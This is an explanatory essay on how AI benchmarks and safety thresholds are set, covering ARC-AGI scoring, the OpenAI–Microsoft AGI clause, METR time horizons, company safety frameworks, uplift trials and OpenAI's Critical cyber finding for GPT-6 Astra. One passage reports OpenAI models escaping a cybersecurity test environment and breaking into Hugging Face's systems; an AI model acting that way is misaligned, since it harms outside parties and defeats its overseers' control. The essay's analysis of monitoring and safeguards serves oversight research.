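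OpenAI did not win the prize, which required open-source code and a far smaller computing budget. A separate leaderboard accepted commercial models if the whole test cost less than $10,000, and only the 75.7 percent result qualified. Even that result's eligibility was uncertain, because o3 had no public price at the time. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the organizers' paper on the next version of the test, estimated that the 75.7 percent run cost $200 per puzzle and the more expensive run $20,000. At $200 each, 100 puzzles would have cost twice the limit, and o3 would have had no qualifying score. ARC Prize now puts the two runs at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that the organizers had paid people.

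OpenAI never released the model that scored above 85 percent. The version of o3 it released in April 2025 scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*.

### How the ARC tests changed

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 with the same format and harder puzzles. This time the organizers measured human performance themselves by testing 407 people in person. The average participant solved 66 percent of the puzzles they attempted. The organizers still kept the prize threshold at 85 percent, so it was not an estimate of average human performance.

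They also kept only puzzles that at least two participants had solved within two attempts, which is why they say that humans can solve all of them. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, objects that some puzzles would pass this filter by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − (8/9)^9 − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)^8, or about 26 percent. A set of puzzles can therefore be "100 percent solvable by humans" even if it contains some that nearly everyone fails.

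ARC Prize made the 85 percent threshold much less important shortly before programs reached it. In 2025 it offered $700,000 for reaching the threshold, and the top contest score it reported was 24 percent. Under the 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a score of 85 percent earns a $150,000 bonus, while the $275,000 Grand Prize goes to the best written-up solution, judged on six criteria. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), four teams then passed 85 percent, and the best scored 91.25 percent.

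ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes. For each level that an AI completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

At first the baseline was the second-best human player on each level. In April 2026, after the launch, the organizers switched to the median player, because one lucky early choice could decide who came second. They also raised the cap on a level score from 100 to 115 percent, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. If the second-best person needs 10 actions on a level and the median person needs 20, an AI that needs 20 would score 25 percent against the old baseline and 100 percent against the new one. ARC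 Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* put the actual effect at half a percentage point. Leading models scored below 1 percent at the time, mostly because they could not finish the levels, so a more lenient efficiency standard hardly helped them.

The organizers again say that people can solve every game, but in the results they published for 25 of the games, people finished in only 145 of 342 plays, or 42 percent. In one game, 2 of 14 players finished.

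Changing the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, affected ARC-AGI-3 scores far more than the new baseline did. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In July 2026 OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness had held back its GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported that the company's next model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

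Here are the scores of three leading models as of early December 2026. The first three columns come from ARC Prize's *Results* and the last from Faisal. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the third column shows the result with the adapter.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, as listed | ARC-AGI-3, Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
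| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Astra ranks first with the adapter, and Fable ranks first without it. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same tools. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move.

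The organizers plan a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027. They design each version to be hard for the AI of its day, so a low first score mostly shows that the design succeeded. The time models take to reach a high score is more informative. They took more than five years to pass 85 percent on the first version, and about six months to go from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent on the third.

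### The AGI clause

EconoTimes (2026), reporting on GPT-6 Astra's two results, observed that OpenAI's announcement had highlighted the higher score and that neither score settled whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it names no test or score. Yet for years, a great deal of money depended on who could declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

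Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a license to its technology. According to OpenAI, the license covered only pre-AGI technology, and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent would determine when the company had attained AGI. The board could therefore cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from the most valuable systems by declaring that AGI had been attained. The clause was meant to keep AGI out of purely commercial hands, but it let one party to the contract decide when it was released from part of its obligations.

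In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it developed systems capable of generating the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The figure came from OpenAI's cap on investors' earnings, not from a theory of intelligence. Because the definition depended on profits, a system that did most of the world's office work might never qualify if it had cheap competitors, while a narrower product without competitors might.

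This profit standard was still a better contract term than the charter's definition because accountants can argue about profits with evidence, although "capable of generating" leaves room for a forecast. WIRED reported in June 2025 that the contract called this second standard "sufficient AGI" and that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could invoke it. The board kept its separate power to declare AGI under the charter.

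The companies rewrote these terms in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized as a more conventional company. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less would depend on the declaration, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The companies did not say in their announcement who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, or what standard they would apply.

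In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft keeps its license until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, with a cap on the total, and no longer depend on the declaration or on how far OpenAI's technology advances. The simplest explanation for the change to the payments is that neither side wanted billions of dollars to depend on a word they could not agree on how to define.

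### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. Its researchers measure how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then check how often a model completes the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fitted a logistic curve to this decline. With logarithms to base 2, the curve is:

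p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work, and the model may finish a task of that length in a few minutes.

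The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80 percent. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives h × 2^(−1.386/β), where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. When β is small, the curve is flat and the two horizons are far apart.

METR estimated, for example, that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. From the same runs and the same curve, a headline writer could report that the model handled tasks of nearly five hours or of under half an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had horizons of 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes, so Opus 4.5 was well ahead at 50 percent and slightly behind at 80 percent.

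The two horizons imply a β of about 0.41 for Opus 4.5 and 0.59 for Codex-Max. Putting these values back into the formula gives each model's chance of success at different lengths:

| Time a skilled person needs | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |

They performed almost equally on tasks of up to an hour. The estimates were also rough, with METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.5 running from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

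METR uses 50 percent for statistical reasons. Adding or removing one task changes the estimate relatively little near the middle of the curve, but a single result can move it a lot at very high or very low success rates. Faulty tasks also make high thresholds hard to measure. If 2 tasks in 100 have a broken answer key, a perfect system scores 98 percent, so nobody can measure a 99 percent horizon directly. The curve still gives a 99 percent horizon, about seven seconds for Opus 4.5, but that figure depends more on the formula than on the model.

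These are good reasons for a researcher who wants to follow a trend, but they have nothing to do with how reliable a system must be to be useful or dangerous. A company that wants to hand its payroll to an AI system needs a success rate far above 50 percent. Someone worried about hackers may care about a much lower rate, because a hacker can try again. At a success rate of 20 percent, ten independent attempts produce at least one success 89 percent of the time.

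METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

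At that pace, the choice of success rate changes the date of a milestone more than it changes the trend. Opus 4.5's 50 and 80 percent horizons differ by a factor of almost 11, or 3.4 doublings, which now take about a year. If the gap stays that wide, someone who requires 80 percent success will announce each milestone about a year after someone who accepts 50 percent. With gaps like those of the two 2025 models, a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would match an 80 percent horizon of between two and a half and five and a half hours, so 27 hours is not the length of job that one can safely leave to a model.

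The second half of METR's title, "getting harder to measure", matters for anyone who wants to use a horizon as a threshold. Someone has to spend 27 hours on a task to establish that it takes that long, and several people have to do so before the figure means much. The tasks that are easiest to score are also not necessarily the ones that matter most in research, where judging the quality of the work can require an expert.

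### Who pays for a wrong line

The ARC Prize's organizers were mostly risking their own and their donors' money when they set the pass threshold at 85 percent. If the threshold was too low, the prize would go to a weaker program than they had hoped for. If it was too high, contestants would work for months and win less. Either mistake was limited to the size of the prize, and the organizers could correct it in the next year's rules.

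A mistimed declaration of AGI could have cost either company far more. Microsoft would have lost technology it had paid billions of dollars to develop if OpenAI declared AGI too early, and OpenAI would have kept paying out a share of its revenue if the declaration came too late. Both companies could hire lawyers and insist on new terms, and they did so until the payments no longer depended on AGI.

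METR pays nobody when a model reaches a given time horizon, and it publishes horizons for both 50 percent and 80 percent success rates. Misreading these figures harms people who had no part in choosing the convention, such as a manager who gives a model a day-long job because a chart shows "27 hours". They cannot renegotiate the success rate, but they can look up the horizon for the rate that suits their purpose.

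## How companies turn a feared harm into a test score

AI companies choose the danger thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so people who might die in an attack planned with an AI model's help cannot pick a stricter threshold the way readers of METR's charts can. To turn a feared harm into a test score, companies first define severe harm, then write a threat model (an account of who might cause the harm and how), describe a capability threshold in words, choose proxy tests, set a score on those tests, and leave a safety margin.

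Companies turn a feared harm into a test score by replacing it, step by step, with things that are easier to measure. For biological weapons, the harm might be thousands of deaths, and the threat model might be someone with a little scientific training who wants to produce a known pathogen but doesn't know how. The capability threshold is then the ability to give this person substantial help. As a proxy test for that ability, the company writes questions about laboratory work. It then picks a score that would worry it and starts to act when a model scores somewhat below that.

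### Defining severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, sets much lower numbers for what it calls a catastrophic risk. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. It also has to involve particular conduct by a model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

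| | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| METR, as one possible definition | thousands killed | billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| Anthropic | no number | no number |

An attack that killed 500 people could therefore be a catastrophe under California law but not a severe harm under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover lesser harms. That reasoning supports a high threshold but doesn't explain why OpenAI set it at thousands of people rather than hundreds.

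Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and declines to adopt any legal definition. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI also covers legal requirements in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A company can therefore work with two definitions, one written by legislators and one by its own staff, so readers need to know which one it is using when it says a model poses no catastrophic risk.

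A company's definition of severe harm also affects which abilities get a threshold. OpenAI has none for persuasion because it concluded that the risks don't fit its definition. Google DeepMind does have one. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that it covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. Mass manipulation can do enormous damage without any single event that kills thousands of people, so a company that defines severe harm by deaths and dollars will find it harder to include.

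### Writing a threat model

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimal set of capabilities it would need to do so. This method doesn't produce thresholds for routes to harm that nobody foresees.

At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. The company tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

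1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** It can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** The harm is large enough to meet the definition.
4. **Net new:** Nobody could cause the harm in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

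The requirement that a risk be measurable suits a testing program but is awkward for a safety policy, because some of the worst dangers are hard to test. For example, OpenAI doesn't set a tracked threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings. Its other reasons include the difficulty of getting fissile material. But a risk that a company can't measure may still be large, and OpenAI does plan to work with the US government on nuclear risks.

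Anthropic also chooses what to test partly by what it can measure. One of its thresholds covers automated research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, it tests for this only in AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess. It also gives a better reason, arguing that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other threats.

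The "net new" criterion needs a starting date, and the choice of date determines whether gradual gains add up. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 30 percent more effective than the previous one did. After four models the attacker is almost three times as effective, since 1.3⁴ is about 2.9, but no model looks alarming compared with its predecessor. Comparing every model with 2021 captures the total increase. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a similar baseline, a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

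Google DeepMind may still consider what other companies' public models can do later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

### The current capability thresholds

The companies then describe the dangerous level of capability, mostly in words. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose the wording. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

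Here are shortened versions of the thresholds that Anthropic published in July 2026 and OpenAI published in April 2025. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a software flaw unknown to the software's maker.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Known biological or chemical weapons** | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. | High: The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats. |
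| **New weapons** | With the model, a well-resourced team can do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. | Critical: The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself carry out the full process of making a biological threat when connected to equipment. |
| **Cyberattacks** | No separate threshold. | High: The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: It develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. |
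| **AI research** | The model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation is dramatically speeding up AI progress. | High: The model is worth as much as a very capable mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher. Critical: It is a superhuman research agent, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. |
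| **Sabotage by the model** | People rely on the model so much, and it has enough access and ability, that it could plausibly sabotage their work and make a later global catastrophe much more likely. | No tracked threshold; OpenAI studies related abilities as research categories. |

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research that speeds up enough to become destabilizing. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some of these areas to catch less extreme risks sooner.

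OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, it was still using the Critical cyber threshold when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model had reached that level for the first time.

Companies still need judgment to apply AI research thresholds that include a number. Anthropic looks for progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and also twice the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If normal progress multiplied effective computing power (computation adjusted for better algorithms) by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 9², or 81. The fivefold rate in OpenAI's Critical threshold would multiply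 it by 9⁵, or about 59,000.

A company whose progress tripled because of AI could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed threshold. The two aren't quite the same measurement, since OpenAI counts the time between generations of models. Somebody also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and how much of the change came from automation rather than more staff or chips. If AI only offsets a slowdown and overall progress stays constant, Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed. It concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

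The biology thresholds have no such numbers. OpenAI asks whether a model gives "meaningful" help, and Anthropic asks whether it helps "significantly". Two honest panels could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had met either threshold.

Companies also attach different obligations to their thresholds. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

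### Choosing proxy tests

To test whether a model meets the threshold of "meaningful" help to a novice, OpenAI's staff develop or adopt automated tests. The company calls them scalable evaluations because they can keep up with frequent releases. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures and check whether a model can use tools, for example to order materials online.

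Such tests can overstate or understate the danger. A model might answer every question correctly and still be little use to someone who lacks the practical skill to apply the answers. It might also fail a written test but give useful help over a week of conversation, once a person has described what went wrong. OpenAI therefore supplements the automated tests with what it calls deep dives, which can include studies in real laboratories and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. These take more time, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when to ask for them.

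OpenAI also uses biological tests as the indicators for its whole biological and chemical category, because biological threats can be more severe. This saves work, but a model's chemical capabilities could reach a dangerous level before its biological ones do.

Whoever runs the tests also has to decide how hard to try to bring out the model's full abilities. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software, since a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. The company still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways of using it.

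Google DeepMind can use its own progress as evidence of how much a model speeds up AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to work much harder at this than it does. With cyberattacks, outsiders might put in much more effort than the company's testers do. Outsiders will find evidence from inside the company harder to check than a test score.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial gets closer to the feared harm than a set of questions does, because it measures how much a model helps people. A trial for biological weapons might work like this:

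1. Recruit people who match the threat model, such as people with science degrees but no experience with weapons.
2. Assign them at random to two groups. Both can use the internet, and one can also use the model with its safeguards removed.
3. Give everyone the same task and the same amount of time. The task might be to write a plan for acquiring a weapon, which specialists can grade without anybody making one.
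4. Have the specialists grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them.
5. Divide the average score of the group with the model by the average score of the group without it. The result is the uplift.

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. People who used the model wrote better plans than people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

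In a hypothetical trial with ten people in each group, those without the model average 20 points out of 100 and those with it average 50, so the uplift is 2.5. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 1.5 to 4.1. A company with a cutoff of 3 could not tell from this trial whether the model was above it.

Because uplift is a ratio, it also depends on how well people do without the model. If the control group had averaged 40 and the other group 70, the gain would still be 30 points, but the uplift would be only 1.75. The ratio is also limited when scores stop at 100. If the control group averages 25, the uplift can't exceed 4, however dangerous the model is, so no model could reach a cutoff of 5. Anyone choosing a cutoff should therefore estimate the control group's score first.

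Danger also may not rise in proportion to a test score. Suppose an attacker has to get through five independent stages and has a 50 percent chance at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 70 percent, the chance of completing all five rises to about 17 percent. Making each stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole attack more than five times as likely to succeed.

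One can use the same reasoning in reverse to derive a cutoff. Let T be the largest increase in the attacker's overall chance of success that a company is willing to accept, as a multiple, and let k be the number of stages that the model helps with equally. If the test score follows the chance of success at each of those stages, the cutoff is T^(1/k):

| Largest acceptable increase in overall success | Model helps with 1 stage | Model helps with 2 stages | Model helps with 5 stages |
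|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| 5 times | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

A company that would accept a tripling of the risk might choose a cutoff of 3 or of 1.25, depending on whether its threat model assumes that the AI helps with one stage of an attack or several. Science can help establish how many stages a model improves, but not whether a tripling is acceptable. That depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, which nobody knows well. It is also doubtful that test scores follow real chances of success, because a model may greatly improve a written plan without helping with the stage at which most attackers would fail.

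### Setting the score and the safety margin

Each of OpenAI's automated tests has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Even when a model reaches this score, the Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action.

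A low score can therefore clear a model without much further work, while a high score leads to a discussion. The quality of the automated tests is especially important when a model scores low, because if the tests have missed an ability, the group may never order the more expensive study that would have found it. The group sends its recommendations about safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

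Google DeepMind builds its safety margin around "alert thresholds," which are supposed to flag early that a model could become dangerous between periodic full assessments. An alert threshold does not have to be a score and may also draw on expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches one, the company examines how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and prepares a response plan, which usually centers on stronger safeguards.

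If the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, however, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This lets the company correct a threshold that triggers false alarms. But the company that would have to pay for stronger safeguards also decides whether an alarm was false, and outsiders can't tell from the change alone whether the reason for it was good. Google DeepMind can also test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if progress becomes too fast for the existing buffer.

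Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between the models it tested and the dangerous level. How long such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and if progress doubles in speed, it lasts about five. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer it needed. That was probably true, although a company that cannot calculate the right buffer could also choose a larger one.

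### Numbers or words in the policy

Some companies have written test scores into their policies. Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, promised in its 2024 policy to begin a full program of dangerous-capability tests once its models exceeded 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Anyone with access to a model could check whether it had passed that threshold. But programming scores are only loosely related to biological weapons, and the threshold works best as an easily measured signal to begin testing for dangerous capabilities. As programming ability improves, every serious model passes the threshold, and it no longer distinguishes between them.

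xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used a different kind of number in its 2025 framework. For release, its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help that they were supposed to refuse. This measures what a model usually does, so it tests the safeguards and not the capability behind them. A company can meet the target by training a model to refuse, which is partly the point. It can also end up with a model that refuses requests like those in the test but answers the same requests in different words.

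Anthropic's 2023 policy used a pass rate on a set of tasks as a warning sign that a model might be able to operate and spread on its own. The following year, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and required a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that tests chosen beforehand could miss new risks or signal danger too early. Its best tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve each one had become impractical.

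OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports part of that argument. Its Astra model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. If its framework had set a threshold score on the original test, OpenAI would have had to either rely on a result it no longer trusted or change its policy just as a model reached the threshold.

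OpenAI published its Critical cyber threshold in April 2025 and did not need to change the wording. But the threshold requires zero-day exploits in "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI never specified how many. Its announcement described expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system. Readers who agree that Astra was dangerous may still be unable to tell at what point it would have reached the threshold.

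Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Google DeepMind likewise expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis".

A company could keep the capability threshold in words and publish new tests and cutoff scores for each model before running the tests. It could then easily replace a contaminated test for the next model, and outsiders could still see whether it had kept to its own numbers. OpenAI already fixes its indicative thresholds before testing, so publishing them at that stage would be a fairly small step, except where the details of a test might help an attacker.

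## Deciding that a model has crossed a danger threshold

Once the test results are in, the AI company itself decides whether its model has crossed the capability threshold. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that crossing cannot be ruled out. Companies increasingly reach the third conclusion, because their models now pass tests that earlier models failed, and those failures were the evidence that the models were safe.

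### Who makes the determination

At OpenAI, staff compile the results of the automated tests into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides what the results mean. According to OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the group's members for one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who has the last word within the group. Leadership then makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

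The group's members therefore owe their seats to the same executive who decides whether to release the model. They also know the model better than outsiders do, which is an advantage of the arrangement. But only the board can overrule the chief executive, and it depends on the company for most of its information.

The group in turn depends on the people who run the tests, and in August 2026 there was a public dispute about who those people were. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, separate senior staff now handle each kind of risk, but the accounts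 differ on whether a team still looks at all the risks together.

Under the Anthropic policy in force in 2025, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the report showed that the model was below the threshold. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Three findings and what they trigger

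In practice, the findings differ in who has to prove what. The table shows their consequences under OpenAI's 2025 framework and the policy Anthropic followed that year.

| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Not crossed** | The advisory group can recommend no further action. | The company keeps its existing safeguards. |
| **Cannot be ruled out** | The company has treated such models as if they had crossed. | The company applies the stricter safeguards as a precaution. |
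| **Crossed** | High: strong safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. | The stricter safeguards are mandatory. |

Treating a model as dangerous when its abilities are uncertain makes sense if missing a dangerous capability could lead to deaths and a false alarm costs money. The limits of the tests are another reason to do so. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't necessarily mean that it has. For example, a model that can't answer questions about laboratory procedures probably can't guide a novice through one, but a model that answers them all might only be good at answering questions.

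Google DeepMind's alert thresholds let it also report that a model is getting close to a danger threshold. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first Critical Capability Level on cyberattacks. It judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revised version might within months. The company released the model, sped up its work on safeguards and planned to test more often. OpenAI could have counted a model in that position as "not crossed", though under its 2025 framework staff are also supposed to start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross.

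### OpenAI's determination on Astra

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, was not involved, but OpenAI was still dealing with the incident when Astra's test results came in.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company had concluded this the night before, based on internal tests run over the previous few days and on expert assessments. Earlier models had reached only the High threshold.

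OpenAI acted before it had a firmer finding. It tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that used the model but did not meet the new rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave a clearer picture of the consequences. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run and a significant amount of research involving Astra were still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work used. When the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it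 was a false alarm and were expected to stop the work if they could not. OpenAI had applied the same burden of proof to Astra as a whole.

It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the threshold and how much from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the incident, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to it. At least one measure followed directly from the August 7 finding. OpenAI already required monitoring when its most capable models used tools in training and tests, and it now extended this requirement to all other use of Astra with tools.

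On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. In the same announcement, it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the largest training run four days earlier.

The formal finding therefore halted no work, because the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company considered that done by September 1. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, since it had acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof. It is less clear whether the company followed its own rule in August, when it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. That work complied only if the controls already amounted to a Critical standard. The 2025 framework had specified security controls for High models but left the Critical standard for later. OpenAI had expected to update the framework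 before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not finished doing so.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after calling it critically dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model that the company had ever made broadly available. The company could release the model despite the capability finding because that finding concerns what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, while the release decision depends on how well the safeguards work.

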